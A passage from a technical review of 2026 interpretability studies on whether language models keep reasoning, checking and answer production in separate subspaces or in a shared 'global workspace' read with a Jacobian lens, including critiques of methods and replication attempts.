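The bottom row is unsurprising because the edit probably changed very little. Most components rescale the activation before they read it, and the activations of a given token tend to have similar lengths. The direction-only result at the last token is more informative because it shows that the late activation's direction is enough to control the predicted month.

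The direction-only failure at the inputs is hard to explain. The word "Four" always follows the same text, so its activation is identical in every prompt that contains it. The original edit therefore replaces it exactly with the activation for another number, and the direction-only edit produces the same vector except for its length. Unless the lengths differ greatly, the two edits should have almost the same effect. The claim that direction matters *only* in late layers depends on this result, though the claim that direction controls the prediction in those layers does not.

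### Subspaces around the predicted token

The two groups of directions that Guda disrupted in the persistent edits described earlier belong to a larger scheme, tested in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. At each layer, it splits the activation into four perpendicular parts, and the two groups are $D$ and $S$:

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F$$

1. $P$ is the part along the row of the token that the model finally predicts.
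2. $D$ covers the few directions that vary most between prompts once $P$ is gone.
3. $S$ covers the next few.
4. $F$ is everything else, or about 99% of the dimensions.

Guda measured how many directions each part effectively uses with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. The ratio is 5 if five directions share the variance equally and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. For questions with one-token answers, $D$ averaged 4.0 in the ten instruction-tuned models and $S$ averaged 10.5. Neither grew with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions.

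These numbers depend heavily on the prompts. When the prompts were story openings to continue, the figure for $D$ rose to 13.6. In follow-up tests, rewording the questions or adding clutter hardly changed the spread, but including more distinct questions widened it substantially. A figure of 4 therefore doesn't measure the size of a fixed output channel.

Guda also reports that the predicted token's row lies 84–87° from the directions of greatest variance, which is no further than chance would put it. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions lies about 89° from any single axis and about 87° from a ten-dimensional subspace. The measured angles therefore don't support Guda's suggestion that models keep most of their variation away from the output.

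### Scrambling the parts during generation

The interventions give better evidence. Guda had ten models continue 80 story openings and, about 70% of the way through the layers, applied a random rotation within one part of the activation, which changed that part's direction but not its length. Guda repeated the same rotation at every generated token because the models could undo a single one. After one early rotation of $D$, the ordinary dense models returned $D$ to within about a degree of its original direction by the second-to-last layer.

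| Part scrambled | Average number of tokens before the text changed | Responses that changed in kind |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| $S$ | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Highest-variance part of $F$ | 6.52 | About as for $S$ |
| Random 12-dimensional subspace | 22.86 | 1.5% |

One story opening describes a scarred spacecraft emerging from hyperspace. The intact Llama 8B continues the story. With $D$ scrambled, it begins by offering to continue the story and asking about the context. With $S$ scrambled, it writes the same first 31 tokens as the intact model, then writes "the crew" instead of "the vessel". Across all models, 77.1% of the responses with $S$ scrambled were the same kind of response as the original but had different content.

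Scrambling $D$ changed the first token in 64% of cases, even though $D$ is perpendicular to the predicted token's row and the rotation can't change the component along that row. The example with "1" and "2" suggests this would happen, since an edit can raise a competitor's score without lowering the predicted token's. Later layers may also respond to the edit and change the predicted token's score.

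The four parts are what Guda calls "measurement bins" that cut through a continuum, not four modules. The third row of the table supports this, because scrambling the highest-variance part of $F$ has much the same effect as scrambling $S$, even though the two are perpendicular and lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

The size of the edits might explain the difference in timing, so the result doesn't establish that $D$ controls the present token and $S$ controls later ones. $D$ varies the most, so rotating it probably moves the activation the furthest. A large edit can immediately change which token ranks first, even when the leading token is well ahead, while a small edit changes the text only when two candidates are nearly tied, which may not happen for several tokens. The opening words also strongly influence what kind of response follows, so an early change is more likely to alter it.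 A fairer comparison would rotate $D$ just enough to move the activation as far as scrambling $S$ does, and would also try starting the edit after the first few tokens.

GPT-OSS 120B is an exception, because scrambling $S$ changed its first token more often than scrambling $D$ did (36.2% against 28.8%). Guda tested only one depth and acknowledges that the random subspace is not a fully clean control. The remaining 99% of dimensions also matter. Part of $F$ changes with every generated token, and rotating that part raised the share of failed responses from under 9% to 92.3%.

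### A counting error that appears near the output

If answer production is a separate job, a model should sometimes have the right result and still write the wrong token. Venkatesh (2026) reports such a case in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. The prompt repeats the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how many times it appears. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answer correctly. Three smaller models don't, although linear probes can read the count from their activations almost perfectly. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 would mean the probe predicts the count without error.

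| Model | Answer for ten apples | MLP that settles the answer | Probe's $R^2$ at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | Layer 14 of 16 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | Layer 26 of 28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | Layer 24 of 28 | 0.977 |

Venkatesh found these MLPs by applying the logit lens before and after each step. In Llama-3.2-3B, the MLP in layer 26 changes the leading number from 10 to 14. All three MLPs are 85–93% of the way through their models, within the range where, according to Lombardo and colleagues' three-phase account, the model writes the winning token. Venkatesh concludes that the models hold the correct count until a late MLP overwrites it.

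The effect of the list's format fits this account. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the apples, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answers 10. The layer-26 MLP adds 1.75 to the wrong answer's lead over the right one when the separators are spaces, but subtracts between 2.1 and 4.1 with the other separators. Llama-3.2-1B fails with any of these separators, but it correctly counts ten repetitions of the digit "1".

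Removing the MLPs gives a mixed result. When the layer-14 MLP's output is set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 for ten apples, and its answer for twelve or fifteen apples changes from 8 to 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the layer-26 MLP's output with its average over lists of different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers follow the true count much better than a constant 14 does. Some of the improvement might come from the replacement itself, though, because the model's usual answer for the list of ten different words is 11.

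The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the models have counted correctly. Venkatesh trained the probes on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions. Each extra apple moves the last token one place later, so a probe can get the count from that token's position even if the model hasn't counted anything. That would also explain why the probe in Llama-3.2-1B already works after the first layer. Varying the number of apples in lists of a fixed length would remove this shortcut, but the models handle such lists badly. When one word in a list of ten was "banana", all five models gave the wrong number of apples, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

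The logit lens doesn't show a correct count either. Just before the decisive MLP, the top-ranked number in Llama-3.2-1B is 12 for every list length that Venkatesh reports from 8 to 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, it is 10 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples. The study therefore gives good evidence that a late MLP can help determine which wrong number a model outputs, but weaker evidence that the MLP overrides a right one.

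### Do reading and writing share one code?

Saldaña Ulloa (2026) argues in *Reading Without a Reader* that language models use "a single entangled code" for reading and writing. In people, by contrast, brain damage can remove either ability without removing the other. The evidence comes from comparing the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, with the unembedding.

The comparison averages four measures of similarity, such as whether each token has the same nearest neighbours in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Saldaña Ulloa rescaled the measures so that two unrelated random matrices score 0 and two identical ones score 1. Six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.23 and 0.35. During training of the 160-million-parameter model, one of the four measures rose from 0.015 to 0.494 and then fell to 0.210, as the matrices became similar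 early on and then partly diverged. By the end of training, the unembedding had moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the embedding had.

The scores are closer to those of unrelated matrices than to those of identical ones, so "entangled" is a strong word for them. The two matrices are also at opposite ends of the model, so their similarity doesn't show whether reasoning, validation and answer production share directions in the late layers.

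Saldaña Ulloa also tested the idea through the models' behaviour, but withdrew the results after finding that the measurements couldn't support them. The first test was meant to show whether models fail at comprehension and production together. A model succeeded at comprehension if it gave the right word a higher probability than one alternative, and at production if it wrote the right word as its top choice. A word that is more probable than every other word in the vocabulary is also more probable than the alternative, so for one-token answers a model can't succeed at production and fail at comprehension. This makes a double dissociation impossible by definition. The same limit applies to comparisons between generating an answer and picking it from a list. Wen and colleagues' damaged models could pick answers that they no longer generated, but the reverse can't happen with single tokens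 if the model always writes its top choice.

A second test removed components of the model to see whether this impaired one ability more than the other. The indices used for the comparison mainly measured the overall damage. A rank-based version avoided that problem but had too little statistical power to single out any component.

The third test found that damage to comprehension and damage to production tended to occur together. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the log-probabilities of the right word, the alternative and the top-ranked word. The two scores were

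$$\text{comprehension} = a - b, \qquad \text{production} = a - c.$$

If an ablation lowers $a$ by 2 without changing the other terms, the comprehension and production scores both fall by 2. Only the probability of one word has changed, but the matching drops look like a link between two abilities. Changes in $a$ accounted for 57% of the variance in comprehension damage and 96% of the variance in production damage. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term algebraically, the correlation fell from between 0.22 and 0.48 to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa also withdrew a claimed link between this behaviour and the similarity of the matrices, and a comparison with models that have separate encoders and decoders.

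The paper concludes that no pair of scores computed from a model's output can isolate reading from writing. This may be true of scores that depend on the same word's probability, but changing the answer labels, or using interchange to predict a specific new answer, avoids the problem. The shared probability is still a good reason to distrust any study that measures two jobs through one token's score.

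### Models with separate state and prediction pathways

Another way to study the division is to build it into a model. In an ordinary transformer, the activations at each token help to predict the next token and also store information that later tokens read. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, argue that these two uses compete. Their argument starts from the training signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the error in the prediction made at token $j$, let $T$ be the number of tokens, and let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at token $i$. The gradient that reaches the weights through token $i$ is

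$$\frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{state}}\Big).$$

The first term improves the immediate prediction and the second improves what the token stores for later. Both adjust the same activations.

To separate prediction from context storage, Monea and colleagues added an extra slot after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra slot, and the original slot stores the context. Later tokens can read all the earlier context slots but only the 64 most recent prediction slots. They also trained a control with the same extra slots, in which the slot that makes the prediction also stores the context. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, and the table gives the reduction in this loss compared with an ordinary transformer.

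| | 53 million parameters | 1.68 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra slots, jobs combined | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| Extra slots, jobs separated | 0.042 | 0.068 |

Separation helped at all five model sizes that Monea and colleagues tried. They emphasise that the total advantage grows with model size, but the table suggests that the growth comes from the extra computation. The part due to separation stays at about 0.02. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.02–0.03 in a billion-parameter model, using a much more efficient design whose prediction stream stores nothing for later tokens.

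In these designs the two streams share most or all of their weights, which makes it hard to tell what each one computes. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave each stream its own stack of layers, or tower. The state tower processes the context, and the prediction tower reads from it but never writes back. In the best version, every prediction layer reads the state tower's final output. This version beat ordinary transformers with equal computation and equal parameters (excluding the vocabulary tables) at all four sizes tested, by 0.042 to 0.079. The advantage was smallest in the largest model, which had only 327 million parameters.

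Both towers contributed to copying from earlier text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared once and "Marie" appears again, a model can predict "Curie" by finding the word that followed "Marie" last time. Attention heads in the state tower mostly recorded which token came before each position, while heads in the prediction tower did more of the matching between the current token and earlier text. Removing the three state heads that attended most to the previous token raised the loss on tokens that could be copied this way by 0.095–0.202, compared with 0.007–0.020 for removing control heads.

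Kim also trained probes to predict the previous token and the next token from each layer. In a version with 12 layers per tower, the previous token stayed readable through the end of the state tower, but the next token never became easy to predict there. In the prediction tower, the previous token gradually became harder to read as the next token became easier to read.

An ordinary 12-layer transformer made the same change abruptly. The loss of the previous-token probe, which is higher when the token is harder to read, rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. The activation still held a clear record of the context up to layer 10, but the prediction largely replaced that record in the last two layers. This supports the idea that answer production in ordinary models is concentrated in the very last layers, which the workspace study in the next section calls the "motor" layers.

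It doesn't show that the two jobs use separate subspaces in those models. The prediction might overwrite the directions that held the context, or it might appear in new directions while the old contents are erased or become harder to read. Comparing the previous-token probe's directions at layer 10 with the directions the unembedding reads would help distinguish these possibilities. The gains from separation may suggest some competition, but an ordinary model could use different subspaces to reduce that competition without removing it completely.

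"Prediction" in these experiments covers more than answer production. Kim's prediction tower locates the earlier "Marie" and computes that "Curie" should follow, so it produces the result as well as writing it. The state tower does not correspond directly to any of the three jobs, because it stores whatever later tokens may need. In an ordinary model, an ablation applied at every token can therefore lower accuracy by damaging this stored context, even if it does not affect the choice of output token. Repeating the ablation at only the last prompt token, and scoring a one-token answer, would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from damage to the stored context.

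## Specialised subspaces or one shared workspace

Most of the experiments so far looked for one small subspace for each job. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), proposes instead that many kinds of reasoning share a single format for their intermediate results. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain's specialised processors work largely in isolation, but information that enters a shared workspace becomes available to many of them.

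Claude models reportedly hold a small, changing set of concepts that they can name, reason with and apply to different tasks, alongside much more processing that doesn't depend on these concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method starts from a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change affects the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. For a small enough change, the effect is approximately the change multiplied by a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives how much each coordinate of the final vector moves per unit of movement in each coordinate of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over starting positions, over current and later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

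$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $L$ is the final layer.

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix and applies the unembedding as usual. The token scores are $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$, and sorting them gives a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

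Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the unembedding row for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, and the later layers on average add half of the second coordinate to the first. An activation of $(0, 4)$ scores 0 for "spider" under the logit lens. Under the J-lens it scores 2 (ignoring the rescaling), because $J_\ell$ turns it into $(2, 4)$. The dot product of the original activation with $(1, 0.5)$, the J-lens vector for "spider", gives the same score. In general, a token's J-lens vector is its row of $W_UJ_\ell$.

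A single prompt's Jacobian combines an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts mostly keeps the general tendency. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens needs no training to match the model's output, but the two approaches are somewhat related in theory. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best least-squares linear readout and works out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers cause them to differ.

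The lens has one vector per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can only appear as two separate words. It also does not show how concepts relate to each other. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit. Unlike the definition above, it includes the final normalisation's learned scaling in each token's direction, so J-lens vectors from different studies may not be directly comparable.

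### Why the J-space is not a linear subspace

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole stream. A subspace made of all their combinations could then contain every possible activation. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the activations that can be written as

$$h = \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ nonzero},$$

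where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and $k$ is usually no more than 25.

For example, with the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and $k = 1$, the set is three rays from the origin. It contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but not their sum $(1, 1)$ or the negative $(-1, 0)$. A linear subspace that contained the first two would have to contain all four. With more dimensions and a larger $k$, the rays become a huge collection of cones.

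The J-space therefore has no rank in the sense used for the logic subspace, and no single projection matrix $UU^\top$. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the set, which Gurnee and colleagues approximate by searching for a few vectors that reconstruct the activation well. The next token's activation may need different vectors. The name is confusing, and *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes the J-space as a subspace. This mistake matters in experiments because removing one fixed subspace is a different intervention from removing whichever J-lens vectors are active at each token.

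To estimate how many vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to the reconstruction until the next one improved it by less than a random direction would. The median was around 25 in the middle layers. Together these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, points out that 10% of the variance is not the same as 10% of the dimensions or information.

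Also, 25 vectors don't necessarily correspond to 25 separate ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any one comma. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words it hadn't read yet. The model was apparently representing the category through its members.

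### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. They compared the geometry of the J-lens vectors at each pair of layers and found three blocks, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. Four other measurements change at roughly the same depths.

| Measurement | Sensory (to about 38%) | Workspace (about 38–92%) | Motor (the rest) |
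|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Near zero | Slow rise | Steep rise |
| How sharply the lens's scores single out a few tokens | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less |
| How often the same top token persists at nearby positions | Near chance | Often | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Most | Slightly larger |

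In one example, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of workspace layers, then switched in the final (motor) layers to "edly", the next piece of the word. The motor layers are therefore the natural place for answer production.

These measurements all depend on the J-lens, so the early boundary might only mark the depth where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the embeddings of two countries in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and measuring where each activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unblended countries. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and then jumped to the other's. This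 test doesn't use the lens, so the model itself does seem to change at that depth.

The late boundary is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew it partly after the fact, without a principled definition of a motor representation, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the workspace layers too. Lombardo and colleagues' writing phase starts at about 79% of depth on average, so the two schemes classify the layers between 79% and 92% differently, although they are based on different models. If the Claude boundaries applied to Kean and Boix-Adsera's models, both logic subspaces they highlight would be in the workspace band, at 61% of depth in Qwen and 44% in Gemma.

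### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. For a source token $s$ and a target token $g$, let the columns of $V$ be their J-lens vectors. The edit is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers the amounts of the two vectors in $h$ even if they aren't perpendicular, and $\sigma$ swaps those two amounts. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

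In the first experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". In the second, the answer depended on an unstated intermediate step. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer to 6.

They then repeated both experiments with concept vectors computed from average differences in activations instead of with the lens. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

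| What they swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that most of the remainder's effect comes from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

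The first column is the weaker evidence. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect swapping them to change that output. Gurnee and colleagues also scaled the edits in that experiment to equal size, although the remainder is naturally almost four times as long as the J-space component. The figures therefore measure each part's effect per unit of length.

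The two-step questions are more convincing because the model never outputs the intermediate word. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained a little of the "8" vector, both swaps should work at the same depths.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different computations can use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the right new answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or its representations of them don't match the vectors for number words. This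 gap matters considerably for a report on reasoning because so many experiments use arithmetic.

### Which tasks fail when the J-space is suppressed

In a broader test on fourteen tasks, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a shorter or longer band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply block the answer.

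| Little or no effect, even over the longest band | Falls well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| MMLU multiple choice | Two-step factual questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | TriviaQA |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a Caesar cipher, writing a sonnet |

Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could use the intermediate results it had written.

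Gurnee and colleagues interpret the split as one between flexible and automatic processing, but it also nearly matches the split between generating and selecting an answer. In most of the spared tasks, the model picks from options or copies from a passage, while in the impaired ones it has to produce its own answer. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, yet they fall on opposite sides of the split. General damage to text generation can't fully explain the results, because the model's predictions for ordinary text mostly survived. Testing the same questions with and without answer options would help separate the two explanations.

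A smaller experiment avoids the problem by keeping the relevant information the same. The model read one of eight passages, such as one in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. So the same fact can guide behaviour through the J-space or without it.

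Detecting the inserted sentence and judging grammar are forms of checking, so at least some checks don't seem to need the J-space. Other verdicts do appear there. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "injection", although the model's reply didn't mention them. The J-space therefore doesn't correspond neatly to reasoning or to validation, but it may hold the result of either when another computation needs it.

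### How closely the lens matches the workspace

An independent researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work publicly agreed that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. The reviewer was more cautious about the J-lens, which misses concepts without a single-token name and gives noisy directions even for those it finds. These errors matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing a J-lens vector may remove only part of a concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also increases the error.

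Gurnee and colleagues make much the same concession, and one of their results supports it. They measured how strongly each layer's MLP amplifies different directions. J-lens vectors were amplified up to about ten times as much as random directions. They take this as a sign that many components read those vectors. But in the early workspace layers, the sparse-autoencoder features most aligned with the J-space were amplified even more, so those features may be closer to the directions the model uses.

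The reviewer also raised a simpler explanation for the two-step results. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris without first working out the country. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should be about equally effective at the same depths. The timing in Claude counts against this explanation. But in the reviewer's reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the shortcut may explain part of that model's behaviour.

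*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens with a plain projection onto the unembedding, to show roughly how much the Jacobian adds. Among 125 cases in Minerva-7B, the J-lens identified 25 in which the model seemed to suppress something it knew, while the plain projection identified 21. All four disagreements in the workspace layers favoured the J-lens. The paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading activations, because the causal tests were small and one of the edits tested made 3 of 25 responses worse.

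### The GPT-2 failure

One attempt to reproduce the J-lens failed. It compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two GPT-2 models by how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, and fitting the J-lens on more text didn't help.

Recovering the next token is a poor test of the workspace claim because the concepts of interest are ones the model is *not* about to say. A lens that read them perfectly would often get the next token wrong. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens rarely matches the next token until the motor layers. The GPT-2 comparison also scored tokens up to five places ahead, and the J-lens again did worse. That test is closer to what the lens is built for, but it still scores the lens on later words in the text rather than on unspoken steps of reasoning.

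GPT-2 may also have little of a workspace, since Han and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. The J-lens's failure on GPT-2 still shows that it isn't a better decoder in every model. A fairer comparison would use questions that the model answers correctly and that have a known intermediate step. It would check how highly each lens ranks the intermediate word compared with unrelated, equally common words, because a lens can score well just by favouring common tokens.

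### Replications in open models

*JLence*, a reimplementation tested on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, includes a prompt of this kind, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. The measurements in *JLence* also showed three bands of layers.

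In the two Qwen models, which lens better recovered the next token depended on model size. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens did as well as or better than the J-lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens matched the model's next token 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The GPT-2 result fits this trend.

*JLence* reproduced five of six headline findings, but not the one that matters most for choosing between the two accounts, that suppressing the J-space selectively harms reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, suppressing the J-space reduced performance by 35.6% on multi-step reasoning and 17.4% on automatic tasks, while removing a random subspace reduced it by 31.8% and 42.9%. That experiment removed a fixed 40-dimensional subspace, so it didn't test the J-space as defined. But in the Qwen models *JLence* did choose the active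 vectors separately for each input, and the random control still did at least as much damage.

The language swap was not selective either. After the Spanish-to-French edit, the models also continued the passage in French. In Gemma-2-9B, swapping "France" for "China" evidently changed something broader than one country, since the model then named Beijing as the capital of Germany with a probability of 0.72.

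*JLence* attributes these failures to the models' size, since the original results come from much larger models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation. It ran eleven families of the original interventions in the same way on three models. Different families succeeded on different models, and the pattern followed how the models had been trained rather than their size. For now, the evidence that the J-space is selective comes almost entirely from Claude.

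### Passing on an answer or computing with it

Even if a model depends on shared directions, they might only carry answers that it has already worked out. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a test for this that uses two prompts. The first prompt places Jeff, who is holding the football, in the room and Bill in the hospital. The second gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen. He and Wu take the output of one part of the model on the second prompt, insert it while the model processes the first, and ask the model where the football is.

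| What the receiving part does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on an answer it already contains | Kitchen |
| Reads "Bill" from it and looks him up in its own facts | Hospital |

He and Wu built a model with 6.9 million parameters whose parts can communicate only through a workspace. With the inserted message, it gave the third answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. A model of the same design, trained on different data, learned to pass on finished answers. Accuracy and ablation results were the same for both kinds of model, so neither measure could distinguish them.

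They also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a point where the model has written a name and must look it up in a table of codes. Inserting another name's representation raised the number of answers of the third kind from 12 to 71 out of 128. They did not test the J-space, but call it a natural next target.

Gurnee and colleagues' swaps answer part of this challenge. A J-lens vector is an average over unrelated text, so the "China" vector doesn't come from a prompt in which the model had already worked out "Beijing". When the answer changes to Beijing for one question and to Asia for another, later layers probably combine the new country with the question. The swaps don't identify which components do this, whereas He and Wu could show that the inserted message changed what the receiving part looked up.

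Their results also show a weakness in the suppression experiment. When they gave a small model a second route between its parts, it lost only 22 of 512 answers in one version and 6 in another after the workspace was removed, yet inserted messages still changed 76 and 134 answers, respectively. A task that survives suppression of the J-space may therefore still use the J-space when it is intact. The same distinction applies to the logic subspace, which may only pass on a verdict already reached.

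### Partly separate neurons

Han and colleagues' study is the main evidence for specialisation. They made pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as $86 + 15$ and $86 + 16$, and used a gradient to estimate each MLP neuron's importance, much as Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues did for edges. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each of the 46 tasks. Tasks in the same domain shared far more of these neurons than tasks in different domains, and replacing the neurons' activations mostly harmed performance in the domain they came from.

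A clustering algorithm that received only the overlaps between tasks closely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance), so the grouping doesn't depend on the researchers' own categories. GPT-2 serves as a control for the possibility that tasks in a domain simply share vocabulary, because it can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

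Still, "modular" is a strong word for these figures. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their important neurons, so most of the neurons that matter for a task are specific to it rather than to its domain. The scoring method also favours neurons that respond to the difference between two prompts. A neuron that does the same work for both prompts would score zero, however many tasks depend on it.

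### How both accounts could hold

Neurons compute results, and the J-space describes the form in which some of those results are stored. Different neurons could therefore work out the sum of two numbers and the mood of a person in a story, yet write both results in a form that the rest of the model can read. Even with this shared form, one would expect low overlap between the neurons, because "nine" and "grateful" have different J-lens vectors and different neurons may write them. Global workspace theory also includes specialised processors alongside the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such processors in Claude, but Han and colleagues' neurons are plausible candidates.

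However, no one has shown that those neurons write to the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the directions that typical MLP neurons write to were amplified no more than random ones, so most neurons evidently don't write directly into the shared format. Measuring the same amplification for the top 0.1% of neurons in each domain would be informative.

The logic subspace could also be compatible with a workspace, because it might be one of the workspace's contents. While a model judges an argument, the J-lens vectors for words like "valid" and "invalid" could be active, and a search on that one task would find them as one or two directions. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe their work as complementary to both studies, but they don't report whether their subspace overlaps with the J-space, and no one appears to have published a test of this as of early December 2026.

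The control tasks don't rule this out. Removing the logic subspace preserves MMLU performance, but so does suppressing the whole J-space in Claude. Two-step factual questions and analogies would be better controls because Claude fails at them without the J-space.

An ordinary projection could show complete overlap between the J-space and any subspace, because the J-lens vectors may span the entire residual stream. One would instead reconstruct the logic direction from at most 25 J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, do the same for its opposite (since the J-space can contain a direction without containing its reverse), and compare both results with those for random directions. Swapping the J-space component and the remainder separately between valid and invalid arguments would then show which of them controls the answer.

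Two ablations in the same model would test whether logic has its own subspace or uses the shared workspace. If removing the logic subspace harms performance on syllogisms but not on two-step facts, and suppressing the J-space does the reverse, the model does this kind of logic outside the workspace. If suppressing the J-space harms both, logic probably uses the workspace, and the logic subspace may be only the part of it that holds the verdict. The result would be hard to interpret in Qwen3-8B, because no one has yet shown selective effects from suppressing the J-space in a model that small.

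## Working out why two analyses disagree about the same subspace

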